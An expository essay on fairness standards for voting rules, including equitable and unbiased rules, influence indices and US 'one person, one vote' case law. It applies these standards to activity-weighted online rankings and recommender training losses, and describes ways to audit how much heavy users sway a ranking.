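A symmetry of a voting rule is a permutation of the voters that leaves the outcome unchanged for every set of ballots. Anonymity requires every permutation to be a symmetry. Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule equitable if, for any two voters v and w, some symmetry moves v into w's position. That symmetry may move other voters as well.

In the district rule, voters 1 and 2 can trade ballots without changing the result, since they live in the same district. Voters 1 and 4 can't trade on their own, but their whole districts can, with 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6 changing places. Every voter can reach every other position through such trades, so the rule is equitable, although only 1,296 of the 362,880 permutations of nine voters are symmetries. A dictatorship is not equitable, because every symmetry leaves the dictator in place. A district rule with districts of very unequal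 size is not equitable either. Bartholdi and colleagues give the example of 1,000 voters in three districts, two of which have a single resident, so those two residents win whenever they agree.

The definition is easier to understand if you think of a rule as a set of seats. A university may write its hiring procedure, with a chair and some ordinary members, before anyone knows who will sit on the committee. Under an anonymous procedure, who sits where never affects the result. Under an equitable one it may, but a voter who can pick a seat has no reason to prefer one over another, even if an opponent then seats everyone else.

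This indifference holds only until people's preferences are known. B's supporters in the example would then much rather have voters 5 and 9 trade districts. Anyone who draws the districts knowing those preferences can gerrymander, which Bartholdi and colleagues treat as a separate problem from equity. Their definition is reasonable, but under it, an equitable rule doesn't protect voters from the person who assigns the seats.

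### How small a winning group can be

A winning coalition is a set of voters who get their way whenever they all agree. Under majority rule, a winning coalition needs more than half of the voters. Under the district rule, four of the nine voters are enough, two in each of two districts. With many large districts, the share of voters needed falls to about a quarter.

Adding levels makes the smallest winning coalition smaller still. Voters can be put in groups of three, those groups in groups of three, and so on, with a majority vote at each level. With ten levels there are 59,049 voters, and as few as 1,024 of them can win, because two out of three is enough at each level. With n voters, this coalition has about n^0.63 members.

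Bartholdi and colleagues go further with a rule they call cross-committee consensus. Imagine 100 professors in ten departments of ten, and ten university committees that each contain one professor from every department. If everyone in some department and some committee agrees, their choice wins, and otherwise the majority decides. Two such groups can't back opposite sides, because every department shares a professor with every committee. The rule is equitable because swapping departments or swapping committees leaves it unchanged, yet one department and one committee, 19 professors in all, can overrule the other 81.

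This design works only for certain numbers of voters. Another rule works for any number. It arranges the voters in a circle and picks the alternative with the longest unbroken run of votes, or uses majority rule if two runs tie for longest. With n voters, some coalition of at most 2⌈√n⌉ − 1 members can then decide the outcome, with some members standing together and the rest spaced out to break up the opposing runs.

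No equitable rule can have a winning coalition smaller than √n. Bhatnagar (2019), in *Voting Rules That Are Unbiased But Not Transitive-Symmetric*, gives a short proof by counting:

1. Let k be the size of the smallest winning coalitions and m the number of coalitions of that size. Together they have mk places. Since all roles are equal, each voter fills the same number of places, mk/n.
2. Pick one of these coalitions. Its k members fill k × mk/n places in all, so at most mk²/n of the m coalitions contain any of them.
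3. But all m coalitions must contain at least one of them, because two coalitions with no member in common could vote for opposite sides and both would have to win.
4. So m is at most mk²/n, which means that k² is at least n.

Bartholdi and colleagues point out that in an election with 140 million voters, √n is nearly 12,000 people, who would find it hard to coordinate. They add that a bloc of about that order of magnitude can usually swing even a majority vote if everyone else votes at random. But this comparison makes the equitable rules look better than they are, because under majority rule the bloc loses as soon as the other voters lean clearly against it. Under the circle rule, 23,665 people in the right positions would beat the other 140 million every time, even though all voters have equal roles.

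### Equal roles for pairs and larger groups

Applying the standard to groups makes it stricter. A rule is k-equitable if, for any two ordered lists of k voters, some symmetry maps each voter on one list to the voter in the same position on the other. With k = 1 this is the standard just described, and with k = n it is anonymity. The district rule fails at k = 2 because voters 1 and 2 share a district, voters 1 and 4 do not, and no symmetry maps a pair from the same district to a pair from different districts.

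Some rules other than majority rule pass at k = 2. In one, seven voters form the committees 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356, and any committee that votes unanimously decides the outcome. Every pair of voters shares exactly one committee, and every two committees share exactly one member, so no pair of voters has a special connection. But a committee of three can outvote the other four voters.

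Such rules are rare, however. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that majority rule is the only 2-equitable, neutral and positively responsive rule for almost every number of voters n, meaning that the share of exceptions shrinks to zero as n grows. Requiring 6-equity instead removes all exceptions, and 4-equity is enough when there are more than 24 voters. Anonymity is therefore a much stronger premise than May's theorem needs. Other rules that give voters equal roles must usually distinguish some pairs of voters from others, such as pairs who live in the same district.

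The results for k = 4 and k = 6 depend on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills thousands of papers. Harper (2026) reports in *Permutation groups, derangements and connections* that Axiom Math announced a complete version of the proof, verified by the proof-checking program Lean, in October 2026.

### Equal influence

One can compare how often voters are pivotal rather than what roles they have. Under a resolute rule for two alternatives, voter i is pivotal for a set T of other voters if T loses on its own but wins once i joins. Two standard indices measure i's influence by counting these sets in different ways.

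- The Banzhaf index is the number of such sets T divided by 2^(n−1), the number of all possible sets of other voters. It is the probability that i is pivotal if everyone else tosses a fair coin.
- The Shapley-Shubik index adds up |T|! × (n − 1 − |T|)! / n! over the same sets, where |T| is the number of voters in T. It is the probability that i turns a losing group into a winning one if the voters join in random order.

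Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026) calculate both for a rule with four voters in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*. Voter a wins with the support of any one of b, c and d, and those three win if they unite against a. This amounts to majority rule with a as a chair who breaks ties.

The other three voters can form eight sets. Voter a is pivotal for six of them, all except the empty set (a can't win alone) and the set of all three (they win without a). So a's Banzhaf index is 6/8, or 3/4. Voter b is pivotal only for {a} and {c, d}, so b's index is 2/8, or 1/4. Voters c and d also have an index of 1/4.

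A voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the probability that the voter is pivotal when the four voters are lined up in random order. Voter a is pivotal when second or third in line, so a's index is 1/2. Exactly one voter is pivotal in every line-up, so the indices add up to 1, and b, c and d get 1/6 each. Banzhaf indices need not add up to 1, and here they total 3/2. On both measures the chair has three times the influence of an ordinary member, although the same rule can be described by weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 with 3 needed to win, which would suggest only twice the influence.

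The two indices differ in what they assume about the other voters. Suppose each of them independently votes for x with probability p. Then a is pivotal with probability 3p(1 − p), and b with probability p(1 − p). At p = 1/2, these probabilities are the Banzhaf indices, 3/4 and 1/4. Their averages over p from 0 to 1 are the Shapley-Shubik indices, 1/2 and 1/6.

A rule is unbiased if, for every value of p, all voters are equally likely to be pivotal. Unbiased rules therefore give everyone equal indices of both kinds. Every equitable rule is unbiased, but not every unbiased rule is equitable. Bhatnagar constructs a rule for 11 voters in which each voter has links to four others. If any voter agrees with all four of them, that voter's choice wins. Otherwise, the majority wins. All 11 voters have the same influence, but the network is so irregular that the rule's only symmetry is the one that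 leaves everyone in place. Dhar and colleagues give a smaller example with nine voters. The √n bound also holds for unbiased rules, because its proof uses only the fact that everyone belongs to equally many winning coalitions of each size, which is true of unbiased rules too.

Voters have equal influence in this sense if their influence is the same on average over hypothetical ballots. It can still differ on the actual ballots. In the district example, before the exchange, voters 4 and 5 were the only ones who could have changed the outcome on their own.

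### Fair rules that never tie

With an odd number of voters, majority rule meets all of these standards and can tie only if someone abstains. With an even number, no resolute rule is both anonymous and neutral, but the weaker standards can permit some resolute, neutral rules that anonymity excludes.

A resolute equitable rule exists for six voters. It can be built from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners, by assigning each voter two opposite corners. Any four voters win, and three voters win if their corners mark out a face. Opposite faces belong to the same three voters, so the 20 faces give ten winning trios, and whenever the voters split three against three, exactly one side wins. All the corners are equivalent, so the voters are too, and each has a Banzhaf index of 5/16. By comparison, in a six-member committee whose chair breaks ties, the chair has an index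 of 5/8 and everyone else has 1/4.

Harper notes that no equitable resolute rule exists for four voters. Which other even numbers of voters allow one is an open problem. In 1960 the mathematician John Isbell conjectured that no such rule exists when the number of voters is an odd number b multiplied by a high enough power of 2, with the threshold depending on b. Harper still lists this as a conjecture.

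Equal influence is easier to settle. Dhar and colleagues determine exactly when the indices can be equal for neutral, resolute rules that are also monotone (an extra vote never hurts an alternative). A rule with equal Shapley-Shubik indices exists unless n is a power of 2 greater than 1, and a rule with equal Banzhaf indices exists unless n is 2, 4 or 8.

For even n, their construction follows majority rule except in ties. For each tied split, it picks one half as the winner, choosing the winners so that every voter belongs to the same number of winning halves. With six voters, there are 20 possible halves, of which ten win. Ten trios have 30 places, or five per voter. With four voters, three of the six pairs would have to win, giving one and a half places per voter, which is impossible. The places divide equally among the voters exactly when n is not a power of 2, and Dhar and colleagues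 prove that a suitable choice then always exists. The resulting rule is unbiased, so it equalizes both indices.

When n is a power of 2, no neutral rule of any kind gives all voters the same Shapley-Shubik index. With four voters, each set T of other voters for which a voter is pivotal contributes 1/4 to that voter's index if T contains none or all of the other three, and 1/12 if it contains one or two. By neutrality, these sets come in pairs, T and the other voters outside T, which contribute equal amounts. Every voter's index is therefore a multiple of 1/6, but equal indices would have to be 1/4. A similar argument based on odd and even numbers works for all powers of 2.

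For the Banzhaf index, the obstacle disappears at 16 voters. Dhar and colleagues rely here on a construction that Meyerowitz published in 1995. But a rule that gives 16 voters equal Banzhaf indices must let some minority beat a majority, because the problem with the even splits would return if every majority won.

The table lists the standards from strictest to loosest, for neutral, monotone rules with two alternatives.

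| Standard | Requirement | Numbers of voters that allow a resolute rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Every permutation of the voters is a symmetry | Odd numbers |
| Equitable rule | Some symmetry moves any given voter to any other's position | Odd numbers and some even ones, such as 6 |
| Unbiased rule | Voters are equally likely to be pivotal at every p | All except 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on |
| Equal Shapley-Shubik indices | Voters are equally likely to be pivotal on average over p | All except 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on |
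| Equal Banzhaf indices | Voters are equally likely to be pivotal at p = 1/2 | All except 2, 4 and 8 |

A rule that meets any of the top three standards also meets every standard below it. Equal Banzhaf indices do not guarantee equal Shapley-Shubik indices, as the 16-voter case shows.

### One person, one vote in American law

The legal principle of "one person, one vote" is another standard. It entered American constitutional law with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Gray v. Sanders* (1963). In Georgia's statewide primaries, the candidate who led in a county won all its unit votes. Fulton County, with 556,326 people, had six units, and Echols County, with 1,876, had two. One resident of Echols County therefore had as much influence as 99 residents of Fulton County. Georgia reduced the disparity while the case was under way, but counties with a third of the population still held a majority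 of the units.

A lower court would have allowed unit votes as long as the disparities were no worse than those in the electoral college. The Supreme Court rejected this and held that everyone who takes part in an election within a geographical unit must have an equal vote, wherever they live in it. For a single statewide office, this comes close to requiring anonymity among the state's voters.

Legislatures differ because their members come from districts. In *Wesberry v. Sanders* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court required congressional districts to be as equal in population as practicable, after Georgia had put 823,680 people in one district and 272,154 in another. *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) extended the principle to both houses of state legislatures. That case came from Alabama, which had last apportioned its seats using the 1900 census and where one senator represented 15,417 people and another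 98,135. Chief Justice Warren wrote that "Legislators represent people, not trees or acres." The Court still allowed small deviations for good reasons.

Anonymity doesn't require districts of equal population, since a single statewide majority vote satisfies it without any districts. Equal districts don't guarantee anonymity either, because the nine voters in the opening example live in equal districts and their rule still fails the swap test. Equal districts do bring a rule closer to being equitable, but only roughly. Population includes children and other residents who can't vote, so two districts with the same population may have quite different numbers of voters.

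The U.S. Supreme Court has also declined to use equal influence as its test. *New York City Bd. of Estimate v. Morris* (1989) concerned a board on which each borough president had an equal vote although the boroughs differed greatly in population. The Court found the arrangement unconstitutional by comparing populations, and it rejected the Banzhaf index as too theoretical.

The choice of test matters most when districts can't be equal, as in a council of countries. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed that each representative's weight be proportional to the square root of the population represented. Bartholdi and colleagues mention that others have since suggested this for the Council of the European Union and a parliamentary assembly of the United Nations. If 10,000 other people in your district each vote by coin toss, the chance that they split evenly and leave the decision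 to you is about 0.8%. With 40,000 it is about 0.4%. Residents of a district four times as large therefore have half the chance of deciding the district's vote, so their representative needs twice the weight to compensate.

But real districts lean by amounts that are hard to predict. If every level of support from 0 to 100% is equally likely in each district, the chance of an even split among N other voters is 1/(N + 1). A voter in a district four times as large then has a quarter of the chance of casting the deciding vote, so equal influence requires giving that district four times the weight, in proportion to its population.

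## Deciding what counts as a ballot in an online ranking

Election law defines what a ballot is, but a website that ranks posts by clicks has no such definition. Its users click, share, watch and comment, so anyone applying the swap test to the ranking must first decide which part of this activity counts as a user's ballot. Two answers are plausible, and the same ranking passes the test under one and fails it under the other.

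### Ten users and two posts

Suppose ten people use a site that shows two posts, X and Y, and puts the one with more clicks on top. Two heavy users click X 20 times each, and eight light users click Y 3 times each. X leads by 40 clicks to 24, although eight of the ten people prefer Y.

One option is to treat a user's whole click record as the ballot, such as "20 clicks on X" for a heavy user and "3 clicks on Y" for a light one. The weight is then part of the ballot, as with the "five votes for x" in Section 1. No matter which users exchange ballots, X still has 40 clicks and Y still has 24, so the ranking is anonymous.

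The other answer is that the ballot is only the user's preference, and the number of clicks is a fixed trait of the user, like the number of shares a shareholder owns. If one heavy and one light user exchange preferences, the heavy user now clicks 20 times on Y, and the light user clicks 3 times on X. X gets 20 + 3 = 23 clicks and Y gets 20 + 7 × 3 = 41. Y takes the lead, so the ranking violates anonymity. Chakraborty and co-authors hold that popularity rankings in general do so.

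In symbols, let a_i be the activity level of user i, meaning the number of actions that i contributes, and let p_i(x) be the share of those actions that i spends on item x. The score of x is then

S(x) = Σ a_i p_i(x),

with one term for every user. Someone who clicks 20 times and spends 15 of the clicks on X has an activity level of 20 and a share of 0.75, and so adds 15 to X's score. The scores are the same whichever answer one prefers. If the ballot is the click record, a_i and p_i change hands together. If it is the preference, only p_i does, and a_i stays with the user.

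When users i and j exchange preferences but keep their activity levels, the score of x changes by (a_i − a_j) × (p_j(x) − p_i(x)). This is zero if the two are equally active or devote the same share of their activity to x. In the example, X loses 17 clicks and Y gains 17, which turns X's lead of 16 into a deficit of 18.

With only two posts, a ranking can be anonymous even if users' activity levels differ, as with the weights of 3, 2 and 2 in Section 1. With three or more posts and a complete ranking, if activity is a fixed trait of each user, adding up clicks is anonymous only when all users are equally active. Suppose one user is more active than another, and the more active one clicks only x, the less active one clicks only y, and everyone else clicks only z. Then x ranks above y, but if the two users exchange preferences, y ranks above x.

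Adding up actions in this way is activity-weighted aggregation. The alternative, person-weighted aggregation, gives each user the same total weight. The simplest version drops a_i from the formula and adds up the shares. Y then wins the example by 8 to 2, and the ranking passes the swap test whichever definition of a ballot one uses.

### Which description fits

The usual defence of counting clicks is that everyone may click as often as they like. Unlike a company issuing shares, the site gives no one extra weight in advance. The eight light users could each have clicked Y 20 times, and Y would then have won by 160 to 40. On this view, a user's ballot is their whole click record, and the rule treats everyone alike because all users choose from the same set of possible records.

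One objection to counting every click, view or comment as a ballot is that users have equal permission to submit them but unequal means. These activities take time, and people have different amounts of free time for reasons unrelated to the items being ranked. Someone with two jobs can't spend six hours a day watching videos, while someone who runs a script can submit thousands of clicks in almost no time. A polling station that let voters rejoin the queue as often as they liked would also give everyone the same permission, but it would favor people who are free all day, and hardly anyone would call it "one person, one vote".

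Platforms try to exclude automated activity. According to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*, the company wants views, likes, dislikes and subscriptions to come from people, not computer programs, and it takes some time to work out which ones are legitimate. If this works, it removes the scripts but not the effect of unequal time, because the views of a retired person who watches all day still come from a person.

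I think the choice between the two descriptions is partly factual, because it depends on what the heavy users would do if they preferred something else. If they clicked X 20 times because they were devoted to X, and would have clicked Y only 3 times had Y been their favorite, then the number of clicks expresses their opinion and belongs in the ballot. But if they would have clicked 20 times on whatever they liked, the number is a trait of the user.

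Engineers often group users by activity, which suggests that much of it is a trait of the user. *InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes questions to people who open the assistant on OPPO phones, and it groups users by how often they have interacted in the past. *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (Gu, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) divides Twitch viewers by the age of their accounts and the number of days on which they visit. Such groups would be of little use if people's activity depended on the particular items on offer. Still, most real activity is probably a mixture of the two, and a designer who can't separate them should run the swap test both ways.

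### Four ways to participate unequally

Whether a ranking violates anonymity depends on how it lets some users contribute more than others. Repeated votes for one item are the clearest problem, because a person who clicks X 20 times adds 20 clicks to its margin over Y.

Upvoting many posts is different from upvoting the same post repeatedly. Suppose a site allows each reader one upvote per post, and among 100 posts one reader upvotes 50 and another upvotes 2. This is approval voting, which is anonymous, and neither reader can add more than one vote to the margin between any two posts. The busier reader does influence more comparisons, because a reader affects only the pairs in which they upvoted one post and not the other. That gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs for the first reader and 2 × 98 = 196 for the second. But a reader who upvotes all 100 posts influences none, so the number of upvotes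 doesn't work as a weight the way repeated clicks do.

Approval voting is a better model for a short list that everyone sees in full than for an endless feed. Voters in an election see the whole list of candidates, while a reader can only upvote the posts that come up. Someone who scrolls through 500 posts a day has many more chances to approve than someone who sees ten. If time limits their upvotes more than taste does, swapping the two readers' tastes can change the ranking.

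Silent users are people affected by a ranking who contribute no actions to it. If the ballot is a user's click record, a silent user's ballot is blank, and swapping it with a heavy user's does not change the totals. A ranking can then be anonymous even if nine in ten readers are silent. If the ballot is instead a user's preference, silent users have one, but it gets no weight because their activity level is zero. In the ten-user example, X would still lead Y by 40 to 24 after adding 100 silent readers who prefer Y.

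A site can't infer silent users' preferences from their clicks, because they leave none. It has to ask them or guess. YouTube surveys viewers, who rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". But it acknowledges that not everyone fills out a survey. The people affected by a ranking may not even have accounts. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, count non-users among those with a stake in how such systems work. Anonymity doesn't settle whether non-users belong on the list of voters, just as it doesn't settle whether a town's tenants do.

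The remaining way is to vote again each day in a ranking that adds the days together. Suppose a site lets each account vote once a day and adds up the votes for a month. One person votes for X on all 30 days, and nine people each vote for Y on 3 days, so X wins by 30 to 27. Each day's vote satisfies anonymity, and separate daily rankings would be no more of a problem than annual elections in which some people vote every year. Adding the days together gives more weight to people who vote on more days. If the daily voter exchanges preferences with one of the others, Y wins by 54 to 3.

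A time window alone does not have this effect. *Downvotes & Dislikes Considered Harmful* (McMillen, 2021) describes Memegen, Google's internal meme-sharing site, whose front page shows the memes that received the most upvotes in the past day. As long as each employee can upvote a given meme only once, the window determines when a vote counts without giving anyone extra votes.

### Which signals a user can repeat

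Most platforms collect several signals at once, and accounts can repeat some of them without limit:

| Signal | Most that one account can add to one item |
|---|---|
| Upvote or like | 1 |
| Follow or subscription | 1 per channel |
| View or play | No fixed limit, where replays count |
| Comment or reply | No fixed limit |
| Watch time | As many hours as the user has |

One person can now add repeat views on YouTube more easily. According to the trade publication PPC Land, since March 31, 2025, YouTube has counted a view each time a Short (a brief vertical video) starts to play or replay, with no minimum watch time. Since August 2026, it has also counted a view from the first frame when somebody hovers over a thumbnail and the video starts to play. YouTube bases most of its analytics on a stricter measure, "engaged views", which counts plays that last some seconds longer or start with a click.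 Even so, the number of engaged views is not the number of people who watched.

Reddit's r/popular feed seems to use both votes and comments to rank posts. Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the top 100 posts every two minutes for 11 months in 2022 and 2023 and analyzed 10,000 of those posts. A post with twice as many votes in the past ten minutes as another had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later, and one with twice as many total comments had 92% higher odds. To better isolate the effect of comments, they also compared posts that had been equally likely to attract them. Those that received more than 11 comments in ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up and about 12% lower odds of moving down.

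So two people who argue in the comments for an hour may help a post more than two people who upvote it and leave. The audit doesn't prove this, because Chan and colleagues counted comments, not commenters, and Reddit's secret formula could discount repeated comments by the same person.

In 2023, Twitter released code for its feed. CSMaP, a research center at New York University, reported the data scientist Jeff Allen's reading of the documentation, in which a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets, so one reply counted as much as 54 likes. An account can reply to a post repeatedly but like it only once, so the action it could repeat had by far the larger weight. X, as Twitter is now called, released new code on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). A copy of this code still adds up likes, replies, reposts, clicks and other actions, each multiplied by a weight.

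However, X applies these weights to predictions. For each post, it estimates the probability that a particular user will like it, reply to it and so on, and the weighted sum of these probabilities determines the post's place in that user's feed. The sum includes no site-wide total of clicks, but other people's behavior affects it through the estimates. According to Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), the best predictors are often the user's own past engagement with similar content and other users' rate of engagement with the item.

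This also complicates the swap test. If two users of a personalized feed exchange their histories, their feeds will swap too, so the outcome to check is the trained model that makes the predictions, which all users share.

### The same weighting inside learned recommenders

To train such a model, engineers adjust its internal numbers until its predictions fit the recorded behavior as closely as possible. The training loss is the total error that they try to minimize. If the loss has one term per interaction, a user with 20 interactions contributes 20 terms. Write d_u for the number of interactions of user u, and L_u for the model's average error on them. Then the loss summed over interactions is

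Σ d_u L_u,

which has the same form as S(x), with d_u in place of the activity level. A loss that takes each user's average first is just Σ L_u, and every user has the same weight.

Suppose the model in the ten-user example consists of a single number q, the predicted probability that a click goes to X rather than Y. A standard measure of error is −ln of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Summed over all clicks, this loss is −40 ln q − 24 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 40/64, or about 0.63, so the model recommends X. If the loss is instead averaged over each user's clicks and then summed over users, it is −2 ln q − 8 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.2, so the model recommends Y. If a heavy and a light user exchange preferences, q drops to 23/64, or about 0.36, in the first model and stays at 0.2 in the second.

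Real systems use more elaborate losses, but the same choice arises. Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, examine a common one called Bayesian Personalized Ranking. It has the form

−Σ_u Σ_i Σ_j ln σ(s_ui − s_uj),

where i runs over the items that user u interacted with, j runs over the items that u did not, and s is the predicted score. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each term is large when the model scores an item that the user skipped above one that the user chose.

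There are too many such pairs to use them all, so engineers sample them. One common method draws as many samples for each user as the user has interactions. The method used for LightGCN, a well-known recommendation model, draws the same number for every user. Liu and colleagues generalize the two by making a user's weight proportional to d_u^α, where α = 1 gives the interaction-summed version and α = 0 gives the equal-weight version. In the ten-user example, X stays ahead as long as α is above about 0.73.

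Liu and colleagues use data that record only whether a user interacted with an item, not how often. Each user's record is therefore an approval ballot, and a heavy user is someone who chose many different items. Even so, the more active half of users supplied 75% to 80% of the interactions in three public datasets of location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews. With α = 1, the average user in that half has three to four times the weight of the average user in the other half.

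Accuracy doesn't clearly favor either version. Liu and colleagues measured the share of the items held back from each user's record that appeared in the model's top 20 suggestions. For LightGCN, equal weights did better on the check-ins (18.1% against 17.7%), and weights proportional to activity did slightly better on both sets of reviews. They also found that data from active users with unusual tastes improved recommendations for users in general. Their own method therefore picks whichever α gives the most accurate suggestions, so it would treat users equally only by coincidence.

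Equal numbers of samples may not remove the whole advantage of active users. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions* (2022) describes another way that activity adds weight. Many models represent each user by a vector, which grows longer with every interaction during training. Two users with similar tastes end up with vectors that point in the same direction, but the more active user's is longer. A longer user vector changes the items' vectors more during training, so the active user has more effect per interaction as well as more interactions. The paper proposes scaling all user vectors to the same length during training.

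Several companies have moved away from the plain sum, to different degrees. YouTube generated a fixed number of training examples per user so that very active users would not dominate the loss, according to *Covington 2016*, Low's reading notes on *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016). Pinterest weighted the errors so that each user in a training batch counts equally, as described in *PinnerFormer* (Pancha, Leskovec and colleagues, 2022). This makes users equal over the whole of training only if they all appear in the same number of batches.

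Other methods reduce the inequality without removing it. *A Simple yet Effective Negative Sampling Plugin for Constructing Positive Sample Pairs* (2026) gives a user with d interactions a weight of 1/log(a × d + 1), where a is an adjustable constant. If that weight applies to each interaction and a is 1, the ten-user example comes out as follows, with one light user's total weight as the unit:

| Total weight of a user with d interactions | One heavy user | X against Y |
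|---|---|---|
| d (plain sum) | 6.7 | 13.3 to 8 |
| d / log(d + 1) | 3.0 | 6.1 to 8 |
| √d (α = 0.5) | 2.6 | 5.2 to 8 |
| Equal | 1 | 2 to 8 |

The correction at OPPO is weaker. Shi and colleagues sum the loss over records and multiply each record's loss by the square root of the product of two weights. The first weight lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and falls as the click-through rate of the user's activity group rises. The second reflects how highly the ranking system scored the suggestions. All else being equal, the correction can shrink a heavy user's advantage by a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7, so someone with 100 times as many records as another user still has at least about 58 times the weight.

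Twitch leaves its training data unequal and adjusts the rankings afterwards. Gu and colleagues report that frequent viewers, as a group, supply about four times as many training samples as new and occasional viewers, which skews the predictions toward frequent viewers' behavior. To compensate, they weight the predicted actions differently for each group when ranking channels. This lets the rankings emphasize different actions for each group, but they all still rely on predictions based mostly on frequent viewers' data.

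The Twitch system also shows that a training loss can count active users more often even when the signal ignores repeated actions. For chatting, following and spending, Gu and colleagues record only whether a viewer did so at least once on a channel in the 14 days after seeing it recommended, so ten chat messages count the same as one. But every recommendation session produces new training samples, so a viewer who opens the site every day contributes many more of these yes-or-no labels than one who comes once a week.

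## Measuring how far heavy users move a ranking

Adding up clicks gives heavy users more weight, but this doesn't always change which posts rank highest. Anyone with access to the activity records can check whether it does by measuring how unequal the activity is, comparing the activity-weighted ranking with a person-weighted one, recomputing the ranking without the most active users, and checking whether heavy users want different things from everyone else. The ten-user example, in which two users click X 20 times each and eight users click Y 3 times each, is small enough to do all of this by hand.

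### How concentrated the activity is

The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, works equally well for clicks. If a_i is the activity level of user i and there are n users, it is

G = Σ_i Σ_j |a_i − a_j| / (2n Σ_i a_i).

G is 0 if everyone is equally active and close to 1 if one user out of many does everything. The example has 16 pairs of one heavy and one light user, and the two users in each pair differ by 17 clicks. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it is 2 × 16 × 17 = 544. The denominator is 2 × 10 × 64 = 1,280, so G is 0.425.

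The effective number of voters is easier to interpret:

(Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i².

The effective number of users is the square of the total number of clicks divided by the sum of each user's squared clicks. If k users are equally active and nobody else contributes, it equals k. In the example, two users click 20 times each and eight click 3 times each, so it is 64² / (2 × 20² + 8 × 3²) = 4,096/872, or about 4.7. The ten users' clicks are therefore as concentrated as those of 4.7 equally active people. Economists use the inverse of this measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

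If another 100 people read the site without clicking, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.425 to 0.95, because most of the people counted now contribute nothing, but the effective number of voters stays at 4.7. A Gini coefficient therefore means little unless its author says which users it counts.

The time window matters too. In X's Community Notes program, volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, measured how unequally the notes were distributed among writers. From the program's start to July 2025, the Gini coefficient was 0.68, and the most active 1% of writers produced 28% of about 1.8 million notes. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index was 0.00088, the value that roughly 1,140 equally active writers would produce.

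The monthly Gini coefficient falls to about 0.5 from late 2023, which Razuvayevskaya and colleagues interpret as the crowd becoming more balanced. That may be right, but monthly figures can't show whether the same people come back every month. Someone who writes ten notes a month for two years looks no more dominant in any single month than someone who writes ten notes in one month and then stops. For a ranking that accumulates votes, the relevant figure is the Gini coefficient for the whole period.

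### Comparing the two rankings

The next step is to compute the ranking twice, once from actions and once with the same total weight for each user. In the example, X gets 62.5% of the clicks but has the support of only 20% of the users, a gap of 42.5 percentage points. For any item x, the gap is

Σ a_i p_i(x) / Σ a_i − (1/n) Σ p_i(x) = Cov(a, p(x)) / ā,

where p_i(x) is the share of user i's actions that go to x, ā is the mean activity level, and the covariance is the average over users of (a_i − ā) times the difference between p_i(x) and its mean. The covariance is positive if more active users favor x more than others do.

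Under the formula, the gap is largest when everyone with above-average activity spends all of it on x and nobody else spends any, and even then it can't exceed the Gini coefficient. In the example, the gap equals the Gini coefficient because there are only two activity levels and the two groups disagree completely. A site with a Gini coefficient of 0.05 can stop the audit here if its items' shares are far apart, since weighting by activity can't move any item's share by more than five points.

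To compare two long rankings, the auditor can count the pairs of items that appear in opposite orders, or compare only the top items, since most readers stop there. A common measure of overlap between the top items is the Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If two top-ten lists share eight posts, their Jaccard similarity is 8/12, or 67%.

Some of the difference between the rankings is noise, because a person-weighted ranking gives a user with three clicks as much weight as one with 300, and three clicks are only a rough guide to anyone's taste. Randomly splitting each user's record in half and comparing the rankings the two halves produce under the same weighting shows how much difference chance alone creates.

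### Removing the most active users

Suppose the auditor now deletes the two heavy users. X loses all its clicks and Y wins by 24 to 0. This looks like strong evidence of undue influence, but deleting people also changes a ranking that counts everyone equally, and it can change a fragile ranking whoever goes. The auditor should therefore also delete two users chosen at random. There are 45 possible pairs:

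| Users removed | Number of pairs | Clicks for X and Y | Users for X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 40 to 24 | 2 to 8 |
| Both heavy users | 1 | 0 to 24 | 0 to 8 |
| One heavy and one light user | 16 | 20 to 21 | 1 to 7 |
| Two light users | 28 | 40 to 18 | 2 to 6 |

When the ranking counts clicks, Y takes the lead in 17 of the 45 possible deletions of two users, so a random deletion has a 38% chance of reversing the order. When it counts users, none of these deletions changes the order. This example has only ten users. On a large site, deleting a few random users should change almost nothing, so a big change after deleting the same number of heavy users is much stronger evidence that heavy users have an outsized influence on the ranking.

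A further control is to delete as many randomly chosen *actions* as the heavy users contributed. If 1% of users supply a fifth of the data, removing them may move the ranking simply because there is less data. If random deletion moves the ranking just as far, the ranking had too little data to be stable. If it moves the ranking much less, the heavy users' opinions must differ from those of other users.

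### Whether heavy users think differently

If activity and preference are unrelated, the covariance in the formula is zero and the weighting changes nothing. If one heavy user preferred X and the other Y, and the light users split four to four, the Gini coefficient would still be 0.425, but X and Y would tie in both rankings.

Shuffling the activity levels directly tests whether activity is related to preference. A computer keeps everyone's preferences fixed, randomly reassigns the recorded activity levels among the users, recomputes the ranking, and repeats this many times. In the example, there are 45 ways to choose which two users get the activity level of 20, and X leads in only one of them, when both are X's supporters. The observed ranking is therefore very unusual among those the same preferences could have produced. This is the swap test on a large scale, and it assumes that activity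 is a trait of the user, not part of the ballot.

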